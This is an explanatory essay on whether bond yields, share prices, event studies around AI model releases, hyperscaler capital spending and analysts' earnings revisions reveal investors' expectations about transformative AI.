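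AI researchers' forecasts have problems of their own. Before the November update, even the AI Futures Project author who expected full automation of AI research soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the update's authors thought it likely in 2027. New evidence may have justified such a large change, but the change shows that bond investors who ignored the group's earlier forecast were ignoring an unsettled estimate. Forecasters also lose reputation rather than money when they are wrong. Chow and colleagues themselves describe the interest-rate argument as only one of several models to consider.

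### Can a trader who is right make money in time?

The first conclusion holds only if someone can profit from correcting the mistake. A trader who expects real rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if rates do rise. If the yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises by 3 percentage points, its price falls by about 59%, so the potential gain is large.

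A trader who bets that AI will raise interest rates must stay solvent until the bet pays off, which could take ten years. By comparison, a bet against Morton Thiokol after the Challenger disaster paid off within minutes. Suppose a fund puts up $10 for each $100 of bonds it sells. If yields first fall by 0.3 percentage points, the bonds gain about 9% and the fund loses almost all the money it put up. This is a realistic danger because Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI releases.

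A successful bet may pay out when the trader values extra money less. If γ is 1 and the trader is five times richer after an AI boom, an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much to them as it is today. If AI causes extinction, the bet pays out only if yields rise beforehand. Someone convinced that catastrophe is coming would do better to borrow and spend now, but few people can borrow for thirty years at the government's interest rate, and one household's spending hardly affects that rate.

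A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original essay, similarly objected that clients pay fund managers to find investments that will rise, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. This seems right about extinction but is less persuasive about growth, because a manager who correctly predicts higher rates can earn a lot for clients who will still be alive to spend it.

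Prices also depend on how much money is behind each belief. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to match payments they have promised, and most would not sell because an AI forecast had changed. Investors who do expect an AI boom may prefer to buy AI shares, leaving few people to make the bet that would correct bond yields. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates would respond even if households were completely short-sighted, as long as financial markets looked ahead. But the two sides disagree about whether financial markets do look ahead about AI.

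Interest rates can also rise when investors don't expect AI to transform the economy. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete with the government for lenders' money, which pushes up yields. In July 2026, Axios reported that Amazon was planning to sell $25 billion of bonds.

### Do the gains go to people who save?

The formula treats the economy as one household, so a single g stands for everyone's consumption growth. If AI makes some people much richer and others poorer, the real rate depends on the consumption growth expected by the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year, but most bondholders live on wages and expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, they would accept a real rate of about zero.

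Caleb Maresca has built a model along these lines, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract. In the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets, while those who price safe bonds miss the capital gains or see their labour lose value.

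Interest rates may also fall if the people who gain most from AI save much of what they gain. Rich households spend a smaller share of their income, so large gains at the top can produce more savings than borrowers want. In the model in Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), optimism about AI raises the real interest rate while companies are investing heavily, but if the boom lasts long enough, the economy ends up with more capital, higher wages and a lower real rate than before.

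Chow and colleagues also found that growth raises real rates in unequal economies if people's individual risks are unrelated to the economy's growth. AI could well break that condition, because the same advance that raises output may destroy a particular person's job. This seems the most serious weakness in the argument from low rates, since bond investors could expect rapid growth and still rationally accept low yields.

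### What AI companies' spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates growth expectations from what companies spend. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026.

The model assumes that a company keeps building data centres until one more would only just pay for itself. The best amount of equipment is then proportional to its productivity, so a jump in spending shows how much the company thinks productivity has risen. The spending projected for 2027 is justified only if AI productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7. That rise alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030.

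Wachter and Wachter then allow for two further jumps of the same size, each with an independent 50% chance. Depending on how many of these jumps happen, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but with a lot of risk.

In the model, the safe interest rate still rises by only about half a percentage point. People save more as a precaution because the outcome is so uncertain, and this offsets most of the effect of higher growth. The extra return investors require on shares rises by about 3 points. If this is right, current bond yields are compatible with investors expecting very fast growth, provided they are unsure enough about it. The growth may also arrive more slowly than the 7% figure implies. In the scenario without further jumps before 2030, AI adds about 30 percentage points of growth by 2050, or roughly 1% a year.

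The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* comments that the spending is a good measure of what AI companies believe, but that turning it into growth requires assumptions about market power and the chance of future booms. The 50% probability, for example, represents maximum uncertainty and is not a measurement. A company might also build data centres to keep customers from going to a rival, even if the industry earns too little to repay the cost. And Wachter and Wachter estimated the chance of booms after 2030 partly from stock-market valuations, so if investors are overpaying for shares, the estimate of long-run growth is too high.

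### Why bonds give a cleaner answer than shares

An inflation-linked government bond pays a known amount of purchasing power, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value having money later. A share price also depends on how much investors expect the company to earn. Share prices are especially hard to interpret as evidence about extreme AI outcomes, because the prospect of a boom may raise them while the prospect of extinction lowers them. Both prospects should raise real interest rates. Shareholders could also miss out on a boom if a government nationalised the company that built transformative AI.

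Less obviously, faster growth may lower share prices in general, because it raises the discount rate as well as profits. If profits grow with the economy forever, the forward P/E is again 1/(r − g). Leaving out catastrophe and uncertainty, r is ρ + γg, so

r − g = ρ + (γ − 1)g

If impatience is 1% and γ is 2, r − g rises from 3% to 11% when growth rises from 2% to 10%, and the price falls from 33 to 9 times next year's profit. If γ is 1, the multiple doesn't change, and if γ is below 1, it rises. Economists disagree about γ, so the effect of transformative AI on share prices is unclear, as Chow and colleagues note. But the real interest rate rises with growth for any positive γ, as long as bondholders expect to share in that growth.

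## Do prices respond to news about AI capability?

Share prices and bond yields depend on many things besides AI. Researchers can set most of these aside by looking at how prices change when news about AI arrives. Since 2023, economists have done this for dozens of model releases, using shares and government bonds.

### How an event study works

An event study must first date the news, which can be difficult. Nvidia's shares crashed a week after DeepSeek released R1. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, which covers 65 AI releases, dates R1 by its release, so only the longest of its three windows includes the crash. News can also leak early. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. A wider window captures leaks and late reactions, but also more unrelated news.

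The next step is to estimate the normal return, meaning what the share would have done without the news. The simplest method is the market model:

normal return = a + b × market return

Researchers estimate a and b from past returns, for example those from 250 to 30 trading days before the release. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, the share should rise 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it rises 2.5%, the abnormal return is 1%. More complex models also adjust for how certain kinds of shares did that day, such as those of small companies or those that had recently done well.

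The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window. For example, abnormal returns of 1.0%, −0.4% and 0.9% on three days add up to 1.5%.

Researchers then have to judge whether chance could have produced that total. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, its six-day total varies by about 4.9% (2% × √6), so a single release is weak evidence unless its effect is very large. Averaging over 29 independent releases cuts the standard error to 0.9%, but the average effect still has to be about 1.8% to be distinguishable from chance. Adding more companies helps less than it would if their returns were independent, because the same unrelated news can move all of them at once.

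With so few events, the usual formulas for statistical significance can mislead. A permutation test avoids them by repeating the calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen dates. The p-value is the fraction of those repetitions that give a result at least as extreme as the one from the real release dates. It is reliable only if the real dates are as good as random, which they would not be if laboratories timed their releases to suit the market.

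Share prices already reflect expected news, so even a perfectly measured reaction to a release shows how much the model surprised investors, not how good it was. Suppose investors think there is an 80% chance that the next model will be strong, and a strong model would make a chip maker's shares worth 5% more than a weak one would. The shares then rise by about 1% if the model is strong and fall by about 4% if it is weak. If investors judge the odds correctly, these moves should average out to about zero over many releases. An average above zero therefore means that AI kept beating expectations, investors were being rewarded for taking risk, or the result was due to chance.

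### Shares after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) tested whether investors favoured companies whose employees could use ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo score 19,265 work tasks by whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task took without lowering its quality. They then used millions of online employee profiles to estimate how much of each company's work consisted of such tasks.

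In the two weeks after the release, the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth by more than 0.4% a day, or roughly 4% in total. Eisfeldt and colleagues found a gap about as large when they compared companies within the same industry, so a rise in technology shares does not fully explain it. Investors also seem to have expected some companies to lose out. In property and rentals, the more exposed companies did worse. Finance shares did badly overall, although the more exposed finance companies did better than the rest.

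The main weakness is that the study covers many companies but only one event. They all share the same two weeks, so any other news that favoured office work over manual work would look like an effect of ChatGPT. More exposed industries also had fewer physical assets and higher valuations, and such shares may react differently to news about interest rates. The gap kept widening for months and passed 9% by the end of March 2023. Investors may have needed that long to work out what ChatGPT meant, but by then a lot of other news had arrived.

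*Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) found no statistically significant effect of ChatGPT's release on the share prices of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. This is weak evidence that the effect was zero. If one of these share prices normally varies by 2% a day, a three-day reaction would have to be about 7% to be statistically significant, or $70 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

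Terada's results for other events are more informative. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, of $1 billion and later several billion, brought no significant reaction either. But Microsoft's shares rose significantly when it put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and Apple's did when it put the technology into the iPhone's operating system. Adding a model to a product gives the company a way to get people to use it and perhaps earn money from it, but doesn't make the model more capable. These reactions are therefore better evidence about deployment and the profit companies make from AI than about capability.

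### Shares around 65 later releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* averages over many more events. It builds an index of AI use from weekly growth in tokens, spending and users on the marketplace OpenRouter. A company has a high AI beta if its shares have recently tended to beat the market in weeks when this index grew quickly. The study compares the 20% of companies with the highest AI betas to the 20% with the lowest around the time of 29 releases from five frontier developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 releases from others.

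The table gives the average return gap between the two groups over six trading days, starting on the day of the release. The t-statistic, in brackets, is the average divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are significant at the usual 5% level.

| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market model | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
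| Five common factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The unadjusted gap of 1.73% overstates the reaction. High-beta shares beat low-beta ones by 0.34% even in weeks without a frontier release, so about 0.4 percentage points of the gap would probably have appeared anyway. The high-beta companies had also done better over the previous year, and shares that have done well often keep doing well for a while. After adjusting for this momentum and five other factors, the gap is 0.93% and significant only at the 10% level. With the other five factors alone, it is not significant even at that level.

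The difference between frontier and other releases is also less certain than it appears in the table. After the fullest adjustment, it is 0.68 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points if the two sets of events are independent, so chance could easily explain it. The events within each set are also not fully independent. The six-day window that begins with GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025 includes the release of Gemini 3 Pro on November 18.

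A share can also have a high AI beta without being what most people would call an AI share. The S&P 500 company with the highest average beta was AppLovin, which helps phone app developers advertise, and the travel company Expedia was near the top. AMD, which makes AI chips, was among the lowest, and the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. So the rise in high-beta shares suggests that investors treat a model release as the same sort of news as growing AI use. That is evidence about expected deployment, and the usage data come from a marketplace that handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens.

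### Bond yields around 30 releases

Government bonds don't depend on AI companies' profits, so if bond yields move when a new model comes out, investors may be changing their minds about the whole economy. Andrews and Farboodi tested this in July 2026 with 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories that most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better.

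Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. To separate their effects, Andrews and Farboodi estimated

Δyₜ = Σ_τ Σ_j αⱼ × 1[t = τ + j] + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change in a yield on day t, τ is a release date, and j runs over the days in the window, counted from the release and negative before it. The term in square brackets equals 1 if day t is j days after release τ and 0 otherwise. Each αⱼ is therefore the typical change in the yield j days after a release, after allowing for any other release nearby. Adding up the α's gives the total change since the window opened. εₜ is everything else that moved the yield that day.

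Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around AI model releases, and they were still lower about six weeks afterward. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news leaked through people with early access, but METR got access to GPT-4.5 only about five trading days before its release, so bond investors would have needed to hear the news well before METR had access.

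Because a release can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

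Andrews and Farboodi tested many maturities and two kinds of bond, and the p-values below correct for this. Besides the permutation test, they ran a shift test, which keeps the real release dates and slides the whole history of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The shift test doesn't require release dates to be random, but it leaves out every release after early July 2025.

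| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Shift, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Shift, 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later forecast | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, the evidence is moderate in the shorter window and not significant in the longer one. For the 17, it is stronger and remains significant under the permutation test in both windows. Testing two windows increases the chance of a false positive. A cautious correction is to double the smaller p-value, which raises the permutation result from 0.039 to 0.078 for all 30 releases and from 0.007 to 0.014 for the 17.

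The contrast between the 17 and the 13 doesn't by itself prove that the two groups differ, since a result can miss significance just because the sample is small. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast had moved and compared that ranking with one based on yield changes. In the shorter window the two rankings were related, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds and a corrected p-value of 0.003 overall. In the longer window the p-value was 0.441, so either the link had faded or other news had obscured it.

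No single release explains the fall in yields around the 17 good-news releases. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but yields still fell when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates. Dropping some combinations did make the fall statistically insignificant. At longer maturities, the fall also remained after they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random comparison dates only from days with other market-moving events, such as US central bank meetings.

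Andrews and Farboodi ran the same test on the S&P 500 and Nvidia, and found no consistent reaction in either, whether the news was good or bad. Nvidia's share price is probably the one people most often cite as a gauge of AI progress, but it did not move consistently around 30 of the most important model releases in three years. Investors may have expected the releases, or they may have learned little from a new model about how many chips its maker would buy. Nvidia's shares are also so volatile that the test could miss a real but modest effect.

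### What changed after the first version

The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used 15 AI model releases from 2023 and 2024, including some from DeepSeek. It reported the median change in yields within 15 trading days of a release. Under the paper's main interpretation, which relied on a simple model of saving, the average release made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either human extinction or an economy with no scarcity.

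These effects are roughly half as large in the 2026 version. If risk aversion is 2, the implied fall in expected yearly growth is 0.049 percentage points per release, compared with 0.104 before. The implied fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome is 0.098 points, compared with 0.208. Estimates often shrink when researchers double a small sample, and these may shrink again. Andrews and Farboodi are also more cautious about what the fall means. They now conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but leave open whether investors expect it to raise or lower growth.

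### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Yields fell when forecasters moved their predicted dates for general AI earlier. In the standard theory, they should have risen, because faster expected growth raises real interest rates. Economists have proposed several explanations.

Investors may believe that better AI will make most people poorer, or at least slow the growth of their consumption, but it is hard to believe that their expectations fell as far as this would imply. A fall of 0.049 percentage points per release adds up to almost 1.5 points over 30 releases, so an investor who began by expecting 2% growth would have ended up expecting about 0.5%.

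This calculation assumes that investors did not become more optimistic between releases, but they may well have. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* tracked the real interest rate that bond prices imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead. The rate fell by a total of about 1 percentage point on 43 release days since January 2023 but rose by about 1 point over the whole period, so it must have risen by about 2 points on other days. PIMCO, an asset manager, did not compare release days with random days, so its figures illustrate the pattern but do not test it.

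The explanation that investors now see extreme outcomes as less likely has a similar problem. It implies that their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance fell by about 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so the estimate must have been at least that high in late 2022. According to the theory, that alone should have added about 2.9 points to real interest rates, but ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded less than 2% at the time.

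Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. If everyone dies, or money stops mattering, ordinary bonds and inflation-linked bonds both become worthless to their owners, so a change in the chance of either outcome should move both prices in the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases, so investors must have changed their minds about something else too. They may have started expecting lower long-run inflation.

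Greater uncertainty could lower yields by making people save more. Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower interest rates more for distant years than for near ones. Andrews and Farboodi found that the rates bond prices imply for periods starting ten years ahead fell by about the same amount at every horizon they examined. Under their assumptions, uncertainty about the economy's growth can therefore explain little of the fall. PIMCO thinks people may be saving more because they fear for their jobs. Both can be right, because a worker may be fairly sure that the economy will grow and still not know whether AI will take their job.

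In the models of Maresca and Caballero, where investors and wealthy savers gain most from AI, yields can fall while expected growth rises. That would fit the Metaculus forecasts. If this happened around the releases, share prices should have risen too, since wealthy households own most shares. The S&P 500 showed no clear rise, although there may have been one too small to detect.

### Safer government debt

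Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that good news about AI makes the US government a safer borrower. Tax revenue rises when the economy grows faster, but spending on health care for the elderly depends mostly on how many people turn 65. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth should have the opposite effect.

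Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth raises the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and should lower yields by about 0.7 points, though a note to the same article puts the fall at about 1 point. They cite an average fall in yields of 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 releases. Using the 0.7-point estimate, each release would need to raise expected productivity growth by only about 0.013 points to explain that fall. This is much more plausible than a 0.049-point fall in expected consumption growth, and good news would be expected to raise growth expectations.

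However, the theory depends on budgets decades away. In the calculation, the government runs net deficits worth $12.5 trillion over the next 30 years, so the whole value of its debt comes from surpluses after 2055. Lawmakers may also give away the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

If investors thought US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. That insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation, and a government that prints its own money is more likely to erode the value of its debt through inflation than to default. But yields also fell on inflation-linked bonds, whose holders are protected against inflation.

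PIMCO estimated that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from the term premium, the extra return investors require for locking up their money for years. Safer government debt would lower this premium, but so would anxious or wealthy households seeking a safe place for their savings. The evidence so far can't separate these explanations.

All of these explanations also leave unexplained the 13 releases that pushed the Metaculus forecast later. If good news about AI lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but yields did not rise around those releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 and 1.3 around the 17. But that forecast was already above 95%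 by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so almost all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many more open-weight models to the sample, which covers 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open-weight. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points within 15 trading days of the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight release. For all 47 releases together, the change was roughly zero.

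Yields moved in different directions around closed and open-weight model releases, which is a serious problem for treating them as a measure of capability. The two kinds of model use similar technology, and Björkegren found that Metaculus forecasts shifted in much the same way around both. If investors were reacting to progress itself, yields should have moved in the same direction each time. Open-weight models tend to be less advanced, but neither a model's performance nor its distance from the frontier explained the difference, and the results for Chinese open-weight models were similar to those for other open-weight models.

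The contrast would make sense if investors care about who gains from a model. A closed model may enrich its maker's shareholders, who save much of their income. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so the gains may spread to people who will spend them. That fits Zhao's finding that companies likely to use generative AI gained when DeepSeek released R1. Björkegren also suggests that open-weight models may lead companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would push yields up.

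The pattern may also be a coincidence of timing. The rise in yields around open-weight releases is the less certain half of the result, because in some tests Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general upward trend. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the distinction that matters most to Andrews and Farboodi. Their sample runs four months longer than Björkegren's and has fewer open-weight models. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less significant. These two careful studies cover nearly the same three years but disagree about which feature of a release matters, and it will probably take more releases to settle the question.

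### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A large advance with a clear date and almost no direct revenue would better test whether investors respond to capability. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Hardly anyone will pay for the proof, so a market reaction would suggest that investors are responding to what the system might do next.

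Nvidia's shares fell 14% on the same day. Government bond yields also dropped, as Andrews and Farboodi would predict. But the reported inquiry into Nvidia's accounting is a more obvious cause of the fall in its shares, and nervous investors selling shares to buy bonds could explain the drop in yields.

The date of the news is also not entirely clear. Lean's maintainers certified the proof, which a computer had checked in that language, on Saturday, November 21, so investors who waited for certification could not trade on it until Monday. Anthropic's shares would be the natural place to look for a reaction, but they had begun trading only the day before the proof came out, so there was no history from which to estimate a normal return.

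Nobody can yet apply Andrews and Farboodi's method to the proof, because their shorter window requires 15 trading days after the event and only nine had passed by December 5. Even when the window closes, the study would cover only one event, and the same window would include the accounting inquiry, Nvidia's delayed filing, and news about AI and cryptography.

If such a study finds no reaction, that will be only weak evidence against the advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers can detect a market reaction to 30% of real advances, and that by chance they find one on 5% of other dates. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that an advance is real should lower it only to 42% if researchers detect no reaction. A detected reaction should raise it to 86%, but only if nothing else happened in the window, and much else happened in November 2026.

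A computer has checked every step of the proof, so researchers don't need share prices to confirm that the advance is real. A price reaction could only show whether investors expect an AI that can do such mathematics to earn money or change the economy. Even to learn that, researchers would have to decide beforehand which prices should move and in which direction.

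## Do earnings revisions anticipate AI demand or follow it?

Analysts usually lower their profit forecasts for a quarter while it is under way. Over the 20 years to the end of 2025, they cut their total forecast for the S&P 500 by an average of 4.3% during the quarter, according to *Analysts Increased EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies for 2nd Straight Quarter* (Butters, 2026). In the fourth quarter of 2025, they raised it by 0.5%. Forecasts for the information technology sector rose 6.1%, those for financial and energy companies rose slightly, and those for the other eight sectors fell.

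The 6.1% rise is exceptional even compared with the last five years, when analysts cut their forecasts by an average of only 1.6%. The 20-year average cut of 4.3% exaggerates how unusual the rise was, because it includes the sharp cuts during the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In the same three months, analysts raised the technology sector's forecast for 2026 by 9.5%. Revisions are an early sign of deployment if analysts made them because they saw demand for AI before companies reported it, but they add little to the companies' own reports if analysts were repeating what companies had just told them.

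### Why forecasts start high

In 2001 the economist Terence Lim argued that even an analyst who cares only about accuracy may publish optimistic forecasts, because managers of the companies analysts cover share more information with those who please them. Since 2000, American rules have barred companies from giving important news to selected analysts first. But analysts still want meetings and phone calls with managers, so the incentive to please them has probably weakened but not disappeared.

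Managers like to beat the consensus when they report, and their cautious guidance helps bring forecasts down. In 2004 Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki described a "walk-down", in which forecasts start the year too high and fall to a level the company can beat. They found it most often when the company or its managers were about to sell shares. At the five-year average rates for the S&P 500, a forecast of $100 at the start of a quarter falls to $98.40 by the end, and the company then reports about $105.80, 7.5% above the lowered forecast. An investor who looked only at the revision would have seen bad news, even though earnings beat the original forecast.

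Analysts also tend to keep their forecasts close to one another's. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after a bold forecast, and that they strayed less from the consensus. Close agreement among analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

And they update slowly. A simple model treats each new forecast as a mixture of the best available forecast and the analyst's old one:

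new forecast = (1 − λ) × best forecast + λ × old forecast

Here λ is the weight on the old forecast. Suppose the old forecast is $5 a share, new information justifies $6, and λ is 0.2. The analyst raises the forecast to $5.80, a revision of 80 cents that leaves an error of 20 cents. In general, the remaining error is λ/(1 − λ) times the revision, so profits should on average beat forecasts that analysts have just raised.

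### What revisions predict

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and three co-authors tested this model in 2019 and found the predicted pattern in forecasts of earnings one and two years ahead. A higher forecast for next year's profits is therefore a mildly good sign for what companies will report. By contrast, growth tends to disappoint after analysts raise their long-term forecasts, such as those for five-year growth.

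Revisions have also predicted share returns. In 1996 Louis Chan, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Josef Lakonishok ranked American shares by how much analysts had recently changed their forecasts. Between 1977 and 1993, the tenth of shares with the most favourable revisions returned nearly 8% more over the following six months than the tenth with the least favourable. Investors, like analysts, seem to have absorbed the news slowly. But Cristi Gleason and Charles Lee found in 2003 that prices adjust faster for companies with many analysts. Dozens of analysts follow Nvidia or Microsoft, so revisions for these companies probably predict little about their later returns.

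Yardeni (2026), in *Are Analysts Irrationally Exuberant About Both Tech and Non-Tech Earnings?*, points out that forecasts for the next 52 weeks usually track what S&P 500 companies go on to earn, except in recessions, which analysts don't foresee. This is compatible with FactSet's finding that year-ahead forecasts have been 5.9% too high on average, because a few recession years with very large errors can raise the average a lot. But forecasts that are accurate in steady times and wrong at turning points are of limited help in judging whether an AI boom is about to start or stop.

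### A test on data-centre spending

Capital expenditure (capex) by the hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet) is a more direct measure of AI demand than profits, which depend on many other things. Most of this capex now goes on data centres and chips. Analysts have badly underestimated it. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied growth of roughly 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Actual spending was therefore at least 25% above the forecast in each year.

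The error for 2026 looks much larger. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, published by the investment firm Coatue, reports that in late 2025 the consensus for 2026 spending was about $518 billion, 65% more than analysts had predicted at the beginning of 2025. That implies an earlier forecast of about $314 billion. The asset manager Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts 2026 spending at $777 billion.

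These two numbers are comparable only if they cover the same companies, and it is uncertain whether they do. Barton mentions Alphabet and Meta as examples, and Vanguard names no companies. However, Barton's $518 billion was 29% more than in 2025, which implies about $402 billion for that year, close to Vanguard's $416 billion.

Two other counts do name the companies they cover. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest guidance from four companies, and *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) adds five companies' spending in the first half of the year to analysts' forecasts for the second half.

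| Source | Companies | 2026 capex | Excess over $314 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitzgerald | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 132% (at the midpoint) |
| Vanguard | not named | $777 billion | 147% |
| Barron's | the same four and Oracle | $799 billion | 154% |

Whichever list is right, spending will be more than double what analysts expected in early 2025. All three totals include some forecasts, but Fitzgerald's four companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Analysts had expected less spending for 2026 than the companies actually spent in 2025.

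Shorter forecasts were more accurate than those made nearly two years ahead. *AI Overdrive* (Cingari, 2026), citing Goldman Sachs, reported that the consensus stood at $667 billion in February 2026, up $127 billion since the start of that earnings season. Analysts had therefore begun the year at about $540 billion. The three totals in the table are 35% to 48% higher than that, which is still a very large error for a forecast one year ahead.

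Analysts kept assuming that growth in hyperscaler capex was about to slow. It grew 75% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Goldman Sachs reported that analysts expected the rate to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. Fitzgerald found that his four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By August 2026 analysts had raised their first capex estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% across Barron's five companies, compared with a usual 33% over the past decade. These sources cover different groups of companies, but that can't explain the rise in Alphabet's estimate from $82 billion to $301 billion.

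Three years of errors in the same direction suggest bias, but they are weaker evidence than three unrelated errors would be because they all come from one boom. Analysts' profit forecasts tend to be too high, but their capex forecasts in this boom have been too low, which fits slow updating better than a wish to please managers.

### Did analysts see the demand coming?

The timing of the revisions suggests that most analysts were following the companies. The consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending rose from $465 billion to $527 billion after companies reported third-quarter results in 2025. It rose by another $127 billion in the next earnings season, as companies published their plans for the year. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), analysts at the research firm CreditSights, write in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* that guidance of $175–185 billion from Alphabet, $200 billion from Amazon and $115–135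 billion from Meta was far above the consensus. They raised their own estimate for the five largest spenders to about $750 billion.

Chip sales show the same order of events. *AI Buildout Is Stimulating The Economy* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia predicted revenue growth of 70% for its next fiscal year, while analysts had expected 45%. Analysts who then raised their forecasts were passing on Nvidia's view of its own orders.

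Some forecasters were ahead of the consensus. In December 2025, when Goldman Sachs put the consensus at $527 billion, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) reported that forecasts of more than $600 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were already common. The companies' own guidance was also too low, rising for Fitzgerald's four companies from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion by July. Copying guidance was sensible because it contained the best information available, but even an analyst who copied it exactly would have forecast too little spending.

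Analysts have been late with bad news too. On July 14, 2026, IBM's shares fell 25% after its revenue missed expectations by 3.7%, and Bank of America and UBS cut their estimates only afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*, cites this to support a claim by Peter Berezin, a strategist at BCA Research, that analysts usually cut profit forecasts only after the shares have fallen. One case can't establish a rule, but investors who waited for those cuts before selling IBM would have missed the chance to avoid the fall.

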